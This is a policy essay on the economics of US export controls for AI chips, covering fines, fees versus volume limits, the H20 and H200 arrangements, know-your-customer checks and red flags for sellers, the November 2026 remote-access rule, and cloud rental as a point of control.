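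A fine that deters may still be the wrong size. Friedman (1981), in *Reflections on Optimal Punishment*, starts from the standard result that the expected punishment should equal the damage, so that it stops only offences whose harm exceeds the offender's gain. He shows that when enforcement is costly, the best punishment may be higher or lower than the damage. Here, even the standard rule would require a fine well above the legal maximum. If the order's expected harm is $10 million and the chance of a penalty is 10 per cent, the fine would have to be $100 million. Because the maximum is tied to the price, it is lower for a cheap chip used in a weapons laboratory than for an expensive one used by an online shop.

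### What the law allows and what BIS has imposed

The U.S. Code's *Penalties* section on export controls sets the fixed sum at $300,000 per violation. Inflation adjustments have since raised it to $374,474, according to BIS's *Penalties* page. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the sum was not adjusted for 2026 because a government shutdown had left a gap in the price data. The fixed sum hardly matters for an order worth millions, since twice the transaction's value is much more.

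Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations. A company faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation, and a person faces up to 20 years in prison. Anyone convicted must also give up the proceeds. For the invented order, a conviction would add the $30 million price and a $1 million criminal fine to the $60 million civil fine. This would lower the thresholds to about 25 per cent when the seller has spare supply and 3 per cent when it is sold out.

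The threat of prison probably matters more than one would guess from these sums, because the company keeps the profit on an illegal sale while the manager who approved it may go to jail. By November 2026 the government had charged seventeen people or companies in six investigations into the smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars, according to Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026).

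The heaviest sanction is loss of export rights. BIS can issue a temporary denial order for up to 180 days at a time without hearing the company first. After certain convictions, the ban can last ten years. Other businesses may not take part in an export transaction with a company under such an order. If a ban would cost a seller $10 billion in profit, a one-in-1,000 chance of a ban adds $10 million to its expected penalty. That is enough to deter a sold-out seller but not one with spare chips. It's doubtful, though, that the US government would ban its main supplier of AI chips from exporting, and the threat deters little if sellers don't believe it.

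BIS rarely imposes the largest fine the law allows. One exception came in February 2026, when it fined Applied Materials, a maker of chipmaking equipment, $252.5 million for shipping machines through South Korea to a Chinese company on the Entity List. The fine was twice the value of the transactions. Mondaq (2026) reports that this is uncommon, because most settlements are lower, and that the fine was the second-highest in the agency's history. BIS also required an audit and imposed a suspended ban on exports.

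Bosch, the German engineering company, fared better in June, when it agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to Huawei (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*). This was a quarter of the maximum penalty. Law360's *Bosch Receives First DOJ Declination Under New Policy* adds that Bosch avoided criminal prosecution after cooperating with the government.

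At the Bosch rate, the fine for the invented order would be $15 million. A seller with spare chips gains $22.5 million from the sale, so it would still profit even if the fine were certain. A sold-out seller would refuse the order if the chance of a fine were above 20 per cent. Companies that expect a discount are more likely to report violations that BIS would never have found, but the discounted fine must still exceed the profit to deter the sale.

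Penalties in smaller cases look even milder. Lambda Research, a US software company, settled 66 alleged violations for $2 million in October 2026, according to Legal 500's *BIS Enforcement Action Highlights Export Control Risks For Software Updates* (2026). The maximum penalty was at least $24.7 million, or $374,474 per violation.

Civil and criminal penalties rose from about $16 million in 2024 to about $324 million in 2025, according to Mondaq's summary of the BIS report. A few cases make up most of these totals. In fiscal 2025 BIS completed 53 civil actions worth $108 million, and $95 million of that came from Cadence, which sells chip design software. The other 52 averaged about $250,000. The 2025 total equals roughly six hours of Nvidia's revenue at its rate in the quarter to October 2026.

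David Peters, a BIS enforcement official, considers the legal maximum fine too low, according to Free Press Journal's *US Goes All-In On Export Controls, Bigger Fines, Tougher Enforcement*. CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* notes that bills in Congress could raise it. Doubling the maximum would halve each threshold, which is the inexpensive way to deter violations that Becker described. His simple comparison leaves out that companies that fear a huge fine may also turn away lawful customers. Crosignani and colleagues found that American suppliers did this to Chinese customers the controls did not cover.

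Fines also apply only to sales that break the rules regulators have set. An American laboratory that buys chips in the United States and trains a dangerous model on them needs no export licence, so the seller faces no export penalty, however much harm the model does.

### Fees and quantity limits

For sales that the law allows, a government can charge the seller a fee for each chip or limit the number of chips sold. If the fee equals the expected harm, the seller and buyer will go ahead only when their joint gain exceeds that harm, so that the sale benefits society as a whole. If the government knew every harm and gain, it could achieve the same result by setting the right limit.

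A government may not know how much harm one more chip will do or how much it is worth to the buyer, and Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper "Prices vs. Quantities" showed that this uncertainty affects the choice between a fee and a limit on sales. A fee fixes what an extra chip costs the buyer but leaves the number of sales uncertain, while a limit fixes the number but leaves the value of an extra chip unknown in advance. Which mistake is worse depends on how fast the harm of one more chip rises as sales grow, compared with how fast its value falls.

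Suppose the government has chosen a fee and a limit that would each lead to the same sales if its forecast were right. Demand then turns out stronger, and every chip is worth $6,000 more than expected. The table shows two invented cases.

| | Harm rises steeply | Harm rises slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Rise in the harm of one more chip, per 1,000 sold | $300 | $100 |
| Fall in the value of one more chip, per 1,000 sold | $100 | $300 |
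| Extra sales that would be best for society | 15,000 | 15,000 |
| Extra sales under the fee | 60,000 | 20,000 |
| Extra sales under the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Loss to society under the fee | $405 million | $5 million |
| Loss to society under the limit | $45 million | $45 million |

Under the fee, buyers keep ordering until the value of one more chip has fallen by the full $6,000. In the steep case, they order 60,000 extra chips, which is 45,000 more than the 15,000 at which value and harm balance. The limit allows no extra sales, which is 15,000 too few. The loss grows with the square of the error, so the fee, with an error three times as large, causes nine times the loss.

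Weitzman's general result, with straight-line slopes, is:

expected advantage of the fee = σ² × (c − b) ÷ (2c²)

Here b is the slope of the harm, c is the slope of the value and σ² is the variance of the surprise in demand. The fee works better than the limit if c is larger than b, and worse if c is smaller.

For chips, b could be large, because the chips that finally give a buyer enough to train the biggest models may do far more harm than those before them. This favours a limit over a fee if the aim is to keep a rival state from training such models. A fee could work reasonably well for chips used to run finished models, since each extra chip lets the user do a bit more of the same thing.

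Chips also last for years, so the danger may depend on a buyer's total stock, not just this year's purchases. In *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, Newell and Pizer extended the comparison between prices and quantity limits to harms that build up this way. For greenhouse gases, they found that a price brings several times the expected net benefit of a quantity limit. A year's emissions barely change the total in the atmosphere, so each extra ton does about the same harm. But one large delivery could multiply a country's stock of advanced chips, so their result may not carry over to chips.

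Weitzman also assumed that a regulator can put probabilities on the costs. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, drops that assumption and finds that well-chosen permits work better than the best tax if there is severe uncertainty about how fast the cost of cutting emissions rises. For chips, the equivalent is uncertainty about how much buyers and sellers lose as a limit tightens. Chinese demand for Nvidia's chips is uncertain in this way because it has depended on what regulators in Beijing allow as much as on price. On balance, the theory seems to favour limits over taxes for controls aimed at a rival state.

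It helps less against dangerous use in general, because a uniform fee and a plain limit both treat all chips alike, while the danger depends mostly on who uses them and how.

### The 15 per cent share of H20 sales

The United States tried something like a fee in August 2025. Nvidia and its rival AMD would pay the government 15 per cent of their revenue from selling Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308 chips to China. President Trump told reporters he had first asked Jensen Huang for 20 per cent, according to Export Compliance Daily's *US Cut of Chip Export Revenue to China Raises Legal Questions* (2025). Some career staff at BIS learned of the arrangement from the news.

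The fee on H20 sales fell by a quarter in a conversation with the seller, which would not have happened if it were meant to match the harm. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and said that China already had the same thing under another name. If he was right, the sales did little extra harm for a fee to correct.

The legal basis was also weak. Former officials pointed out that the export control statute forbids charging for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. The US Constitution also bans taxes on exports, in a clause Snider quotes. Peter Harrell, a national security official under President Biden, did not expect Nvidia or AMD to sue, because they had agreed to the terms.

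Nvidia said in its filing that month that it had not yet shipped any H20s under the new licences, Capital Brief reports. Colette Kress told investors that officials had expressed an "expectation" of 15 per cent but had published no regulation requiring it, according to Fortune (2025). Nvidia sold roughly $50 million of H20s in the quarter to October 2025, and 15 per cent of that would have been only $7.5 million.

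### The 25 per cent charge and the volume limit on the H200

The terms for the H200 combined a charge with a limit. The charge is a duty on imports into the United States. It comes from a proclamation that Trump signed on 14 January 2026, the Federal Register's *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). JD Supra describes the BIS rule of the same month as carrying out Trump's plan to take 25 per cent, but the rule contains no fee.

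A US import duty can apply to chips bound for China because they must first pass through the United States. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the BIS rule offers case-by-case review only for shipments that leave from the United States, and an independent American laboratory must test samples there first. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* explains that the duty falls on chips not intended for use in the United States, since the proclamation exempts chips for US data centres, research, start-ups and several other domestic uses. The proclamation also rules out drawback, the refund that importers can normally claim when they re-export goods.

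The proclamation's reasons concern American manufacturing. It says the United States uses about a quarter of the world's semiconductors but fully makes only about 10 per cent of the chips it needs. Neither the proclamation nor the BIS rule estimates the harm an H200 might do in China, so there is no sign that anyone set the 25 per cent figure to match that harm.

Such a charge is only loosely related to harm, because whether it stops a sale depends on whether the seller has spare chips, though the danger is the same either way. On the invented $30 million order, a 25 per cent charge comes to $7.5 million. If the seller has spare chips, its gain falls from $22.5 million to $15 million and it still wants the sale. If it has sold out, the order goes from being worth $3 million more to it than the next buyer's to being worth $4.5 million less, and it will refuse unless the buyer pays more.

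For a given chip, the volume condition limits the total TPP (the legal measure of processing power) sent to China and Macau to half of what the seller has shipped to users in the United States since the chip's launch. If Nvidia had supplied 800,000 H200s to American users, it could send up to 400,000 to China. The limit rises with American purchases and isn't based on how many chips Chinese buyers would need to do something new and dangerous. An exporter must also certify that its sales to China won't delay any American customer's order for its advanced chips. A company with a queue of American buyers might struggle to certify that, though the rule allows for normal waiting times.

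The licences apparently also limited each approved buyer to about 100,000 H200s, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). That would allow about a million chips across the ten companies Washington had approved, but actual deliveries were much lower. *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress in July 2026 that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. By November several large Chinese internet companies had received about 10,000 each, according to Reuters reporting in Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China*.

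Beijing was restricting imports and wanted the buyers to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland. The American limits may never have had to stop a sale, so the low numbers are not evidence that the limits would have worked.

### The country caps of the AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule was a much broader attempt to control quantities. It required licences worldwide for AI chips and some model weights (the numbers that training adjusts), and it capped the total computing power that companies could ship to each of many countries. It made exceptions for small orders and for data centres that the government had approved in advance.

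In Weitzman's terms, a country cap suits harm that rises steeply, because it can keep a country below the amount of computing power that officials consider dangerous. It is a crude tool for other purposes, because a hospital and a weapons laboratory in the same country draw on the same allowance, and the hospital gets nothing once others have used it up. When a cap makes chips scarce in a country, buyers there may offer more for them, and the seller can keep the extra money, which under a fee would have gone to the government.

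BIS never enforced the rule, so the caps were never really tested. The rule disappeared, along with the exceptions and the control on model weights, when the remote-access rule brought in more targeted licence requirements (Holland & Knight, *Controls In The Cloud*, 2026).

### The government's share of the proceeds

The government collects a fee only if the sale goes ahead, unlike a fine, which it collects when someone breaks the rules. Harrell warned that the H20 deal created "perverse budgetary incentives" for agencies to issue licences that damage national security. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected on similar grounds. Fortune reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was meanwhile presenting the arrangement as a model for other companies.

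The sums are small for the US government, though not for BIS, and would give the Treasury little incentive. A quarter of the $2.4 billion in licensed Hopper sales in the three months to October 2026 would be $600 million, or somewhat less if importers declared a value below the final price. That is nearly twice the $324 million in export penalties for the whole of 2025.

The government's later decisions also count against the strongest version of Harrell's worry. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia pushed for permission to sell its newer Blackwell chips to China and that the administration never gave it. Huang estimated that China could be worth $50 billion a year, and a 25 per cent share of that would have been $12.5 billion. Money may still have influenced the decision on the older chips. Describing his talk with Huang, Trump said he wanted Nvidia to "pay us as a country something" in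 return for lifting the restriction.

Defenders of the sales reply that the country benefits from them. Trump said the H200 policy would support American jobs and manufacturing and benefit taxpayers, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. Kessler argued in a BIS press release that controlled sales would strengthen the "American technology ecosystem". Nvidia's spokesperson made a similar case for the H20, saying American AI technology could become the world's standard.

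These replies amount to a claim that a chip sale also has an external benefit, which society should subtract from the harm. Counting such a benefit is legitimate, but the claim is hard to reconcile with the charge, because a government that believes a sale helps the whole country has no reason to tax it more heavily than a sale at home.

The charge is better defended as a share of the profit that the government's permission makes possible, like the fee a state charges a mining company for the right to dig. The charge would then not need to be connected to harm, and preventing harm would depend entirely on the licence conditions, including the exporter's assurance that no weapons programme will use the chips.

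## Know-your-customer checks and what the law counts as knowledge

When an exporter assures the government that no weapons programme will use its chips, it is vouching for someone else's conduct. The reliability of that assurance depends on what the exporter has found out about the buyer and on how the law treats an exporter that has found out very little.

### What a seller should ask

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the most detailed official list of questions for AI chip sellers to ask. It came out the day after the agency announced it would drop the AI Diffusion Rule. A seller that follows the guidance first asks for the customer's full name, address, contact details, website and line of business, and for a copy of the business licence if the customer is new. The seller also asks what part the customer plays in the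 deal, since the company placing the order may only be a middleman.

The seller then checks ownership by asking where the customer and its ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of owners, are headquartered. US rules treat a Chinese company's Singapore subsidiary much like the Chinese company itself, so a Singapore address alone doesn't show that the rules allow the sale.

It is also harder to establish who owns a buyer than who the buyer is. In September 2025 BIS extended its Entity List restrictions to any company at least half owned by listed parties, but two months later it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China. Thompson Hine's *BIS expands entity list end user controls to cover affiliates* (2025) points out that the rule covered ownership, not control. If a listed company held 45 per cent of a buyer and chose all its directors, the rule would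 not automatically have applied to the buyer. BIS treated such a case as a warning sign that required more checking, and acknowledged that accurate ownership data is hard to get in some countries.

The seller then asks whether the customer will use the chips, keep them in stock, resell them or rent them out. A reseller should name the next buyer. A cloud company should attest that it does not provide chips for training AI models on behalf of companies based in China or another country under a US arms embargo.

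The delivery address may be a warehouse, so the seller also asks where the chips will be installed. It requests a written statement from the data centre that the user is allowed to operate there and that the building can run the servers. BIS recommends visiting the site or sending an independent auditor.

Finally, the seller compares the order with the rest of the file. A freight company has no obvious need for a thousand AI servers, and a phone number from a country that doesn't match the customer's stated location is a reason to ask questions. BIS suggests extra scrutiny for data centres of 10 megawatts or more. Sastry and colleagues estimate that 10 megawatts can power roughly 8,000 H100s, not counting the power needed for cooling.

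Nearly all of this information comes from the customer, who also signs the certification. The main exception is the site visit, which is only recommended. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind And Replace* (2025) interpreted the guidance as an attempt to get companies to check more thoroughly voluntarily, under threat of tougher enforcement, instead of rationing shipments as the AI Diffusion Rule would have done. However, Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department Of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* (2025) warned that BIS could count a failure to adopt the list against a company in a later enforcement case.

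### Knowledge without certainty

Some export rules apply regardless of what the seller knows. A company that ships an H100 to China without a licence can face a civil fine even if it made an honest mistake. Other rules depend on what will happen to the chip after delivery and generally apply only if the exporter has "knowledge" of the forbidden use.

"Knowledge" has a wider meaning in export law than in conversation. It covers being sure of a fact or substantially certain that something will happen, and also, as National Law Review explains, being aware of a high probability of either. The regulations allow officials to infer that awareness when a company consciously disregarded facts it had or wilfully avoided learning the facts. They do not define how high the probability must be.

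Jensen Huang's testimony to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026 shows why the legal definition of knowledge matters. He said he believed that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it "believed was diverting or would divert chips ...", according to Global Times' *Nvidia CEO says company's responsibility is to 'comply fully' with US policy* (2026), a report in Chinese state media. He added that he had not believed this of Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company under investigation for smuggling. A seller can be aware that diversion is quite likely without believing that it is happening or will happen, so Huang's statement, even if true, would not settle whether Nvidia had knowledge in the legal sense.

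KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "willful blindness" after questioning him in private two days earlier. The phrase resembles the legal idea of willful avoidance, but Mast's remark to reporters is not a legal finding. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with export controls.

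### Red flags

A red flag is a fact about a transaction that should make the seller stop and ask for an explanation, though it is not proof of anything. If the explanation is satisfactory, the seller may go ahead. If the seller ships without asking, BIS can use the flag as evidence that the seller disregarded what it saw.

BIS has kept adding to its list of red flags. It introduced eight in December 2024, according to Covington's *US Department of Commerce strengthens export controls on advanced computing* (2024), and by September 2025 its permanent list was numbered up to 29. The May 2025 guidance has eleven more, written for AI chips. Several concern addresses: a home address on an order far too large for personal use, a virtual office, or premises shared with a company on a government blacklist. Others concern a customer with little online presence, one that won't disclose where its parent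 company is based, or a data centre whose operator cannot show that it has the power and cooling for the servers.

Two of the eleven together cover nearly every customer that has joined or kept up with the AI boom. One applies to any customer that received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, when the controls began. The other applies to any customer that received some before then and has received significantly more since. Nvidia's data-centre revenue more than doubled in the year to October 2026 alone, so customers whose purchases have stayed flat since 2022 must be rare.

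A seller learns very little from a warning sign that almost every buyer displays. Such a sign may even do some harm if compliance staff get used to clearing flags as a formality and check a fake address as briefly as they check recent growth. The flags about buildings and electricity look more useful, because an honest buyer can usually resolve them with documents it already has.

### The advantage of not asking

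A seller that checks a customer thoroughly can lose the order. The check also creates a record that investigators can use to establish what the seller knew and when, if the chips later turn up in a Chinese military laboratory. A seller that never asks gets the money and creates no such record.

Under BIS's older, general know-your-customer guidance, which is part of the export regulations, exporters have no duty to verify what a customer tells them unless there is a red flag or a specific requirement to do so.

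Suppose 100 similar companies each want to buy 1,000 chips for $30 million, and ten of them are fronts that will send the chips to China. If the seller asks each company for proof of where it will install the chips, eight of the ten fronts will refuse. Four of the 90 honest buyers will also refuse, perhaps because they regard the site as a trade secret.

Before asking: 10 ÷ 100 = 10 per cent chance that a given buyer is a front

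After a refusal: 8 ÷ 12 = 67 per cent

After an answer: 2 ÷ 88 = 2.3 per cent

If the chance of diversion is 10 per cent for each buyer, the seller could plausibly say that it wasn't aware of a high probability for any particular buyer, and fill all 100 orders. It could not say that about a buyer with a 67 per cent chance. If it asks the question, it should refuse twelve sales that would otherwise have looked lawful. Refusing them costs $270 million if the seller has spare chips, or $36 million if it has sold out and the next buyers pay 10 per cent less, but it also stops eight of the ten fronts. If the legal test depends only on the seller's own estimate of the probability, the seller makes more money by not asking and leaving that estimate at 10 per cent.

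The law bans wilful avoidance of knowledge, and BIS's May 2025 guidance tells exporters that they may not "self-blind". But proving avoidance requires showing that someone suspected the truth and chose not to confirm it. An email telling the sales team not to ask about end users would be enough evidence, but a sales team that never thought to ask leaves no comparable record. The ban therefore works better against a company that puts its policy in writing than against one that underfunds its compliance department.

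Managers still have reasons to ask. They could go to prison, and a seller that hopes to stay in business for decades may value its reputation with the government more than twelve orders. Those reasons are weaker for a distributor set up last year.

### What the remote-access rule changes

The November 2026 rule applies to chips bound for data centres abroad that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and the other embargoed countries. An exporter that wants to show it had no knowledge of such renting must "obtain and be able to provide" enough information about the data centre's own customer checks, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). Another law-firm article, in National Law Review (2026), takes this to mean that exporters are expected to keep records of those checks.

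In practice, the seller asks the data centre how it screens its customers. The data centre has to show whether people or companies from the embargoed countries directly or indirectly own or control any of those customers. If it refuses or cannot provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the problem before shipping.

The change from 2025 is one of degree in the wording and quite large in effect. The May 2025 guidance said only that a customer's unwillingness to give information "may be a red flag". Under the new rule, the twelve refusals in the example each create a presumption of knowledge, and the seller can't escape by skipping the question, because then it has nothing to show for any of the 100 buyers. Asking now protects 88 sales, where before it endangered twelve. (The example assumes that all the buyers are foreign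 data centres and that the fronts plan to rent the chips to Chinese companies instead of shipping them there.)

The checks have to go beyond a list of account holders. Holland & Knight note that the control can also apply when a data centre's customer is from a permitted country but trains models for a Chinese company or supplies models to one. The seller is then answering for a company three steps down the supply chain. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) adds that data centres outside the United States have their own duty to investigate, which BIS wrote partly to stop companies from escaping the rule through a restructuring or spin-off.

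The controls still apply after delivery. A seller shipping without a licence must tell the recipient that a later switch to restricted use needs BIS's permission. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) advises data centres to write bans on restricted use and resale into their contracts, along with rights to audit customers and cut off their access. The firm also advises lenders to include export controls in their checks before financing a project. A lender's questions may carry more weight than a chip seller's, since the borrower needs the money before it can order anything.

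The presumption addresses buyers that don't answer, but not buyers that lie convincingly. A data centre can hand over complete forms that its customers filled in falsely, and the seller will then have the record it needs. In the example, two of the 88 buyers that answered are fronts of this kind. The presumption might make false papers more common, because fronts that used to refuse to answer now have to provide some. The rule had been in force for only two weeks when Huang testified, so nobody yet knows how BIS will judge a file that was complete but false.

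### A new company with a large order

Suppose a company registered in Portugal in March 2026 orders 10,000 H100s that December for $300 million, to rent them out, but has no visible customers. The chips don't need a licence on the basis of destination alone, so whether the sale requires one depends on what the seller knows about how they will be used.

| What the seller finds | Why BIS treats it as a warning | What an honest start-up might say |
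|---|---|---|
| The company is nine months old | BIS tells sellers to look for companies formed after October 2022 | The boom in AI created the business |
| It has never bought AI chips | No purchases before October 2022 | It did not exist then |
| Its website is a single page | Little presence online | It wants three large tenants, not the public |
| It cannot show a power supply | The data centre must affirm that it can run the servers | The grid connection is due in the spring |
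| It cannot say where its users are based | A cloud company must affirm that they are not Chinese | It has no users yet |

Each explanation is reasonable, but a front company would give the same ones. The five flags do not establish knowledge by themselves, though a seller that shipped based on this file without asking further questions would find it hard to argue that it had not disregarded them.

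The useful questions are those whose answers a front company would find expensive to fake. The chips would draw about 12.5 megawatts before cooling, based on the Sastry figure. The seller can ask the utility about a contract for that much electricity, and a visitor can see whether the building has a substation.

The lack of customers matters more than it appears to, because lenders usually want to see a tenant before they lend. A company with $300 million to spend and no tenant must have found the money some other way, perhaps from a wealthy shareholder or a backer such as Nvidia itself. The May 2025 list doesn't include a question about where the money comes from, which seems a real gap.

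Under the remote-access rule, the seller should also collect information about how the data centre checks its customers. The data centre has no customers yet, so the data centre company can produce a screening policy but no results. It is arguable whether this makes the company "unable" to provide sufficient information. The company would cross the rule's threshold by renting 758 of its 10,000 chips to Chinese firms, so the policy would have to work from the first large contract.

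A cautious seller might ship 1,000 chips once the company has named its first tenants, and the rest as the company signs and screens others. That is easy for a seller that has sold out, but the same seller with unsold stock would be tempted to accept the company's screening policy and ship everything at once.

### Who can check best

Business Today's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang faces bipartisan Senate fury over chip smuggling* reports that Huang told senators diversion probably happened at "our customer's customer's customer". If he is right, the diversion happened three sales away from Nvidia, the company with the most to lose from a scandal.

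The chip seller has power over everyone below it in the supply chain. A data centre that wants next year's chips will answer questions from Nvidia that it might ignore from a distributor. Nvidia may also see orders that reach it through several server makers, so it could notice when the same address appears under different company names, but its own records don't show who logs in to the machines.

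A distributor is close enough to visit the buyer, but it has the least reason to be strict, because it earns its margin on the resale and a buyer it turns away can try another distributor. It is probably the weakest place to rely on a check. A dishonest distributor also does great damage, since the paper trail often passes through it.

The cloud company knows the user best and can act on what it learns by suspending an account the same day, whereas a seller cannot recall a chip. But the cloud company earns rent from that account, which gives it a reason not to ask about the user, and one that exists to serve Chinese renters will not report itself.

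For rented chips, the best arrangement is probably for the cloud company to check its users and the seller to check the cloud company, which is roughly what the remote-access rule requires. This arrangement does not help when the chips never reach a cloud company. Only the seller and the distributor can discover this, by confirming that the servers arrived and are running where the buyer said they would be.

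### Two schemes for cloud companies

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued for putting the duty to check customers on cloud companies in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023). They proposed that the US government set a threshold of computing power high enough to cover only the development of the most capable models. Cloud companies would verify the identity of customers above the threshold, keep records, and report high-risk cases to the government. The threshold would change with the technology, and other countries would need to adopt similar rules, or customers would rent elsewhere.

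They argued that this would be more precise than restricting chip sales, since a provider can limit how much computing power a customer gets and withdraw it at any time. Their scheme could also serve both purposes of chip controls, by closing gaps in the rules against China and by giving the government early warning of a worrying advance in AI, whoever made it. Early warning depends on the threshold being well chosen. Customers can split a project between providers, and better algorithms reduce the computing power that a given capability requires.

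In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a narrower rule. American cloud companies would have had to verify the identities of their foreign customers and the people who ultimately owned them, and ensure that their foreign resellers did the same. They would also have had to report when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The identity checks came from a January 2021 executive order on cyberattacks, and the reporting requirement came from Executive Order 14110.

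The comment period closed in April 2024, and the department does not appear to have issued a final rule since. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the basis for the training reports but did not remove the older order behind the identity checks.

The stalled 2024 proposal would have covered computing power rented from data centres in the United States. National Law Review observes that the 2026 remote-access rule does not by its terms reach such rentals, because chips in an American data centre have never been exported. A foreign customer that an overseas data centre must now investigate could ask for the same service in Virginia. Egan and Heim's scheme could require cloud companies to check American customers renting in the United States, which neither the 2024 proposal nor the 2026 rule would do.

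### What banks have learned

Egan and Heim took the idea of customer checks from banks, which have used them for decades to stop criminals from laundering money. The US Government Accountability Office studied eleven American banks in 2020 and estimated that complying with the main anti-money-laundering law cost the smallest about 2 per cent of operating expenses and the three largest under 1 per cent. Verifying customers' identities accounted for a little over a quarter of the compliance cost on average.

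Ronald Pol estimated in *Policy Design and Practice* in 2020 that the worldwide anti-money-laundering system intercepts less than 0.1 per cent of criminal money and costs more than a hundred times what it recovers. The figures are rough because nobody knows how much criminal money exists. They also leave out crimes that people abandoned because moving the proceeds had become too difficult, so they probably understate how well the system works.

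In an experiment published as *Global Shell Games*, Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants and emailed thousands of firms that set up companies for clients, asking for a company whose owner would be hard to trace. International standards require such firms to identify the real owner. Nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identity documents, and about a fifth asked for none at all. These firms create the companies whose owners a chip seller later tries to identify.

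Checking customers is in some respects easier for chip sellers than for banks. A large bank has millions of customers and moves money in seconds, whereas orders for thousands of AI chips are few and take months to fill, and the chips need a building with a large power supply. A seller can afford to spend $100,000 investigating a $30 million order, a third of one per cent of the price. No bank could spend that on an ordinary current account. The low yield of bank checks is therefore a poor guide to what a careful check on a large chip order would find, though it is a reason to doubt forms that customers fill in themselves.

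An American bank that suspects a customer must file a confidential report with the government, even if it isn't sure that anything is wrong, and the law protects it from being sued for doing so. A chip seller can volunteer its suspicions to BIS, but the export rules mainly govern whether it may ship, so a doubt it writes down serves chiefly as evidence against it if it ships anyway. A duty to report doubts, with similar protection, would make it less risky for sellers to record them and so reduce the incentive not to ask.

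### The customer with nothing to hide

Better checks of this kind would still mostly be about who the customer is. BIS applies some of its flags to American buyers, out of concern that they might pass the chips on. The May 2025 list has only one question about training AI models, which is whether the customer is doing it for a company from an embargoed country. It has none about what the model will be able to do, or how its developer will test and guard it.

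Checks on ownership do little to prevent dangerous use by a permitted customer. A biotechnology company in Boston with named owners, a long trading history and its own server room would pass every check, and the seller's file on it would be the same whether the company's model designed vaccines or pathogens.

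## Renting computing power instead of buying chips

If the Boston company had rented its computing power instead of buying servers, the provider would have kept the chips and could have switched them off. A buyer can move a chip, resell it or run it for a decade. After delivery, the seller can withhold repairs, updates and the next order, but it can't take the chip back. When chips are rented, their owner can meter, limit or end the renter's access within hours.

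Access to rented chips is easier to control than chips a customer owns, but only while the customer's work is still running. A customer who has finished training a model can download it, and a single copy may run on a few dozen chips. Ending the contract on day 100 does not stop the customer from using a model it finished training and downloaded on day 90.

US export controls initially covered possession of chips, which left a gap for remote use. Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) gives the example of a chip that stays lawfully in an overseas data centre while a customer in a restricted country logs in and uses it. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of American AI chips as the United States tightened its rules on China, according to National Law Review, and data centres there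 sold the computing power to Chinese companies. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* reports that Megaspeed alone used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips this way.

### Is restraint cheaper for a company that rents?

Nvidia mainly sells its chips. Google mainly rents out the ones it designs, and a neocloud rents out chips it has bought. A company that rents out chips can refuse a customer at any time, but it may not want to.

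Suppose a cloud company rents 1,000 chips to one customer at $3 an hour each, an invented price, which brings in $72,000 a day. If it drops the customer, it saves about $3,000 a day in electricity, assuming 1.25 megawatts at $100 per megawatt-hour. The debt, the building and the staff cost the same as before, so the company loses $69,000 for every day the chips stand idle:

New tenant after 30 days: 30 × $69,000 = $2.1 million

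No new tenant for a year: 365 × $69,000 = $25 million

Refusing the hypothetical order for 1,000 chips cost the seller $3 million when it had sold out and $22.5 million when it had chips to spare. The cloud company's losses are surprisingly similar, though the exact amounts depend on the assumed rent. Whatever the rent, both companies lose little by refusing customers in a shortage and a lot in a glut. A cloud company with idle chips is like a seller that has already made its product, so it loses nearly the whole price of a refused order, not just the profit margin. If it borrowed to buy the chips, it also has to make monthly loan payments.

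Renting mostly changes when a company has to decide whether to trust a customer. A chip seller has to judge the buyer before delivery, largely from documents, and cannot stop the buyer's work afterward. A cloud company can start a customer it has doubts about on 50 chips, see what happens, and cut off access if it discovers in the fourth month that the customer is a front.

The cloud company therefore takes on the motive to sell widely, though Nvidia keeps some of it because it takes a share of the rent at the neoclouds it backs. Cloud companies and Nvidia may still want different rules. A customer who is not allowed to buy chips has to rent them, so a cloud company can gain from limits on sales while it opposes limits on renting. Nvidia could lose customers under either kind of limit. When chips are scarce, a company like Google, which also builds its own AI models, has a reason to refuse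 outsiders because it can use the chips itself. But it would then be choosing customers by their commercial value, which has little to do with how dangerous they are.

### What a cloud company can see

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist, Egan and colleagues, 2024) describes four ways cloud companies could help regulators: securing the hardware and the models on it, keeping records, verifying what customers do, and enforcing rules by cutting customers off. Enforcement depends on verification, since a company can only act on a violation it can recognise.

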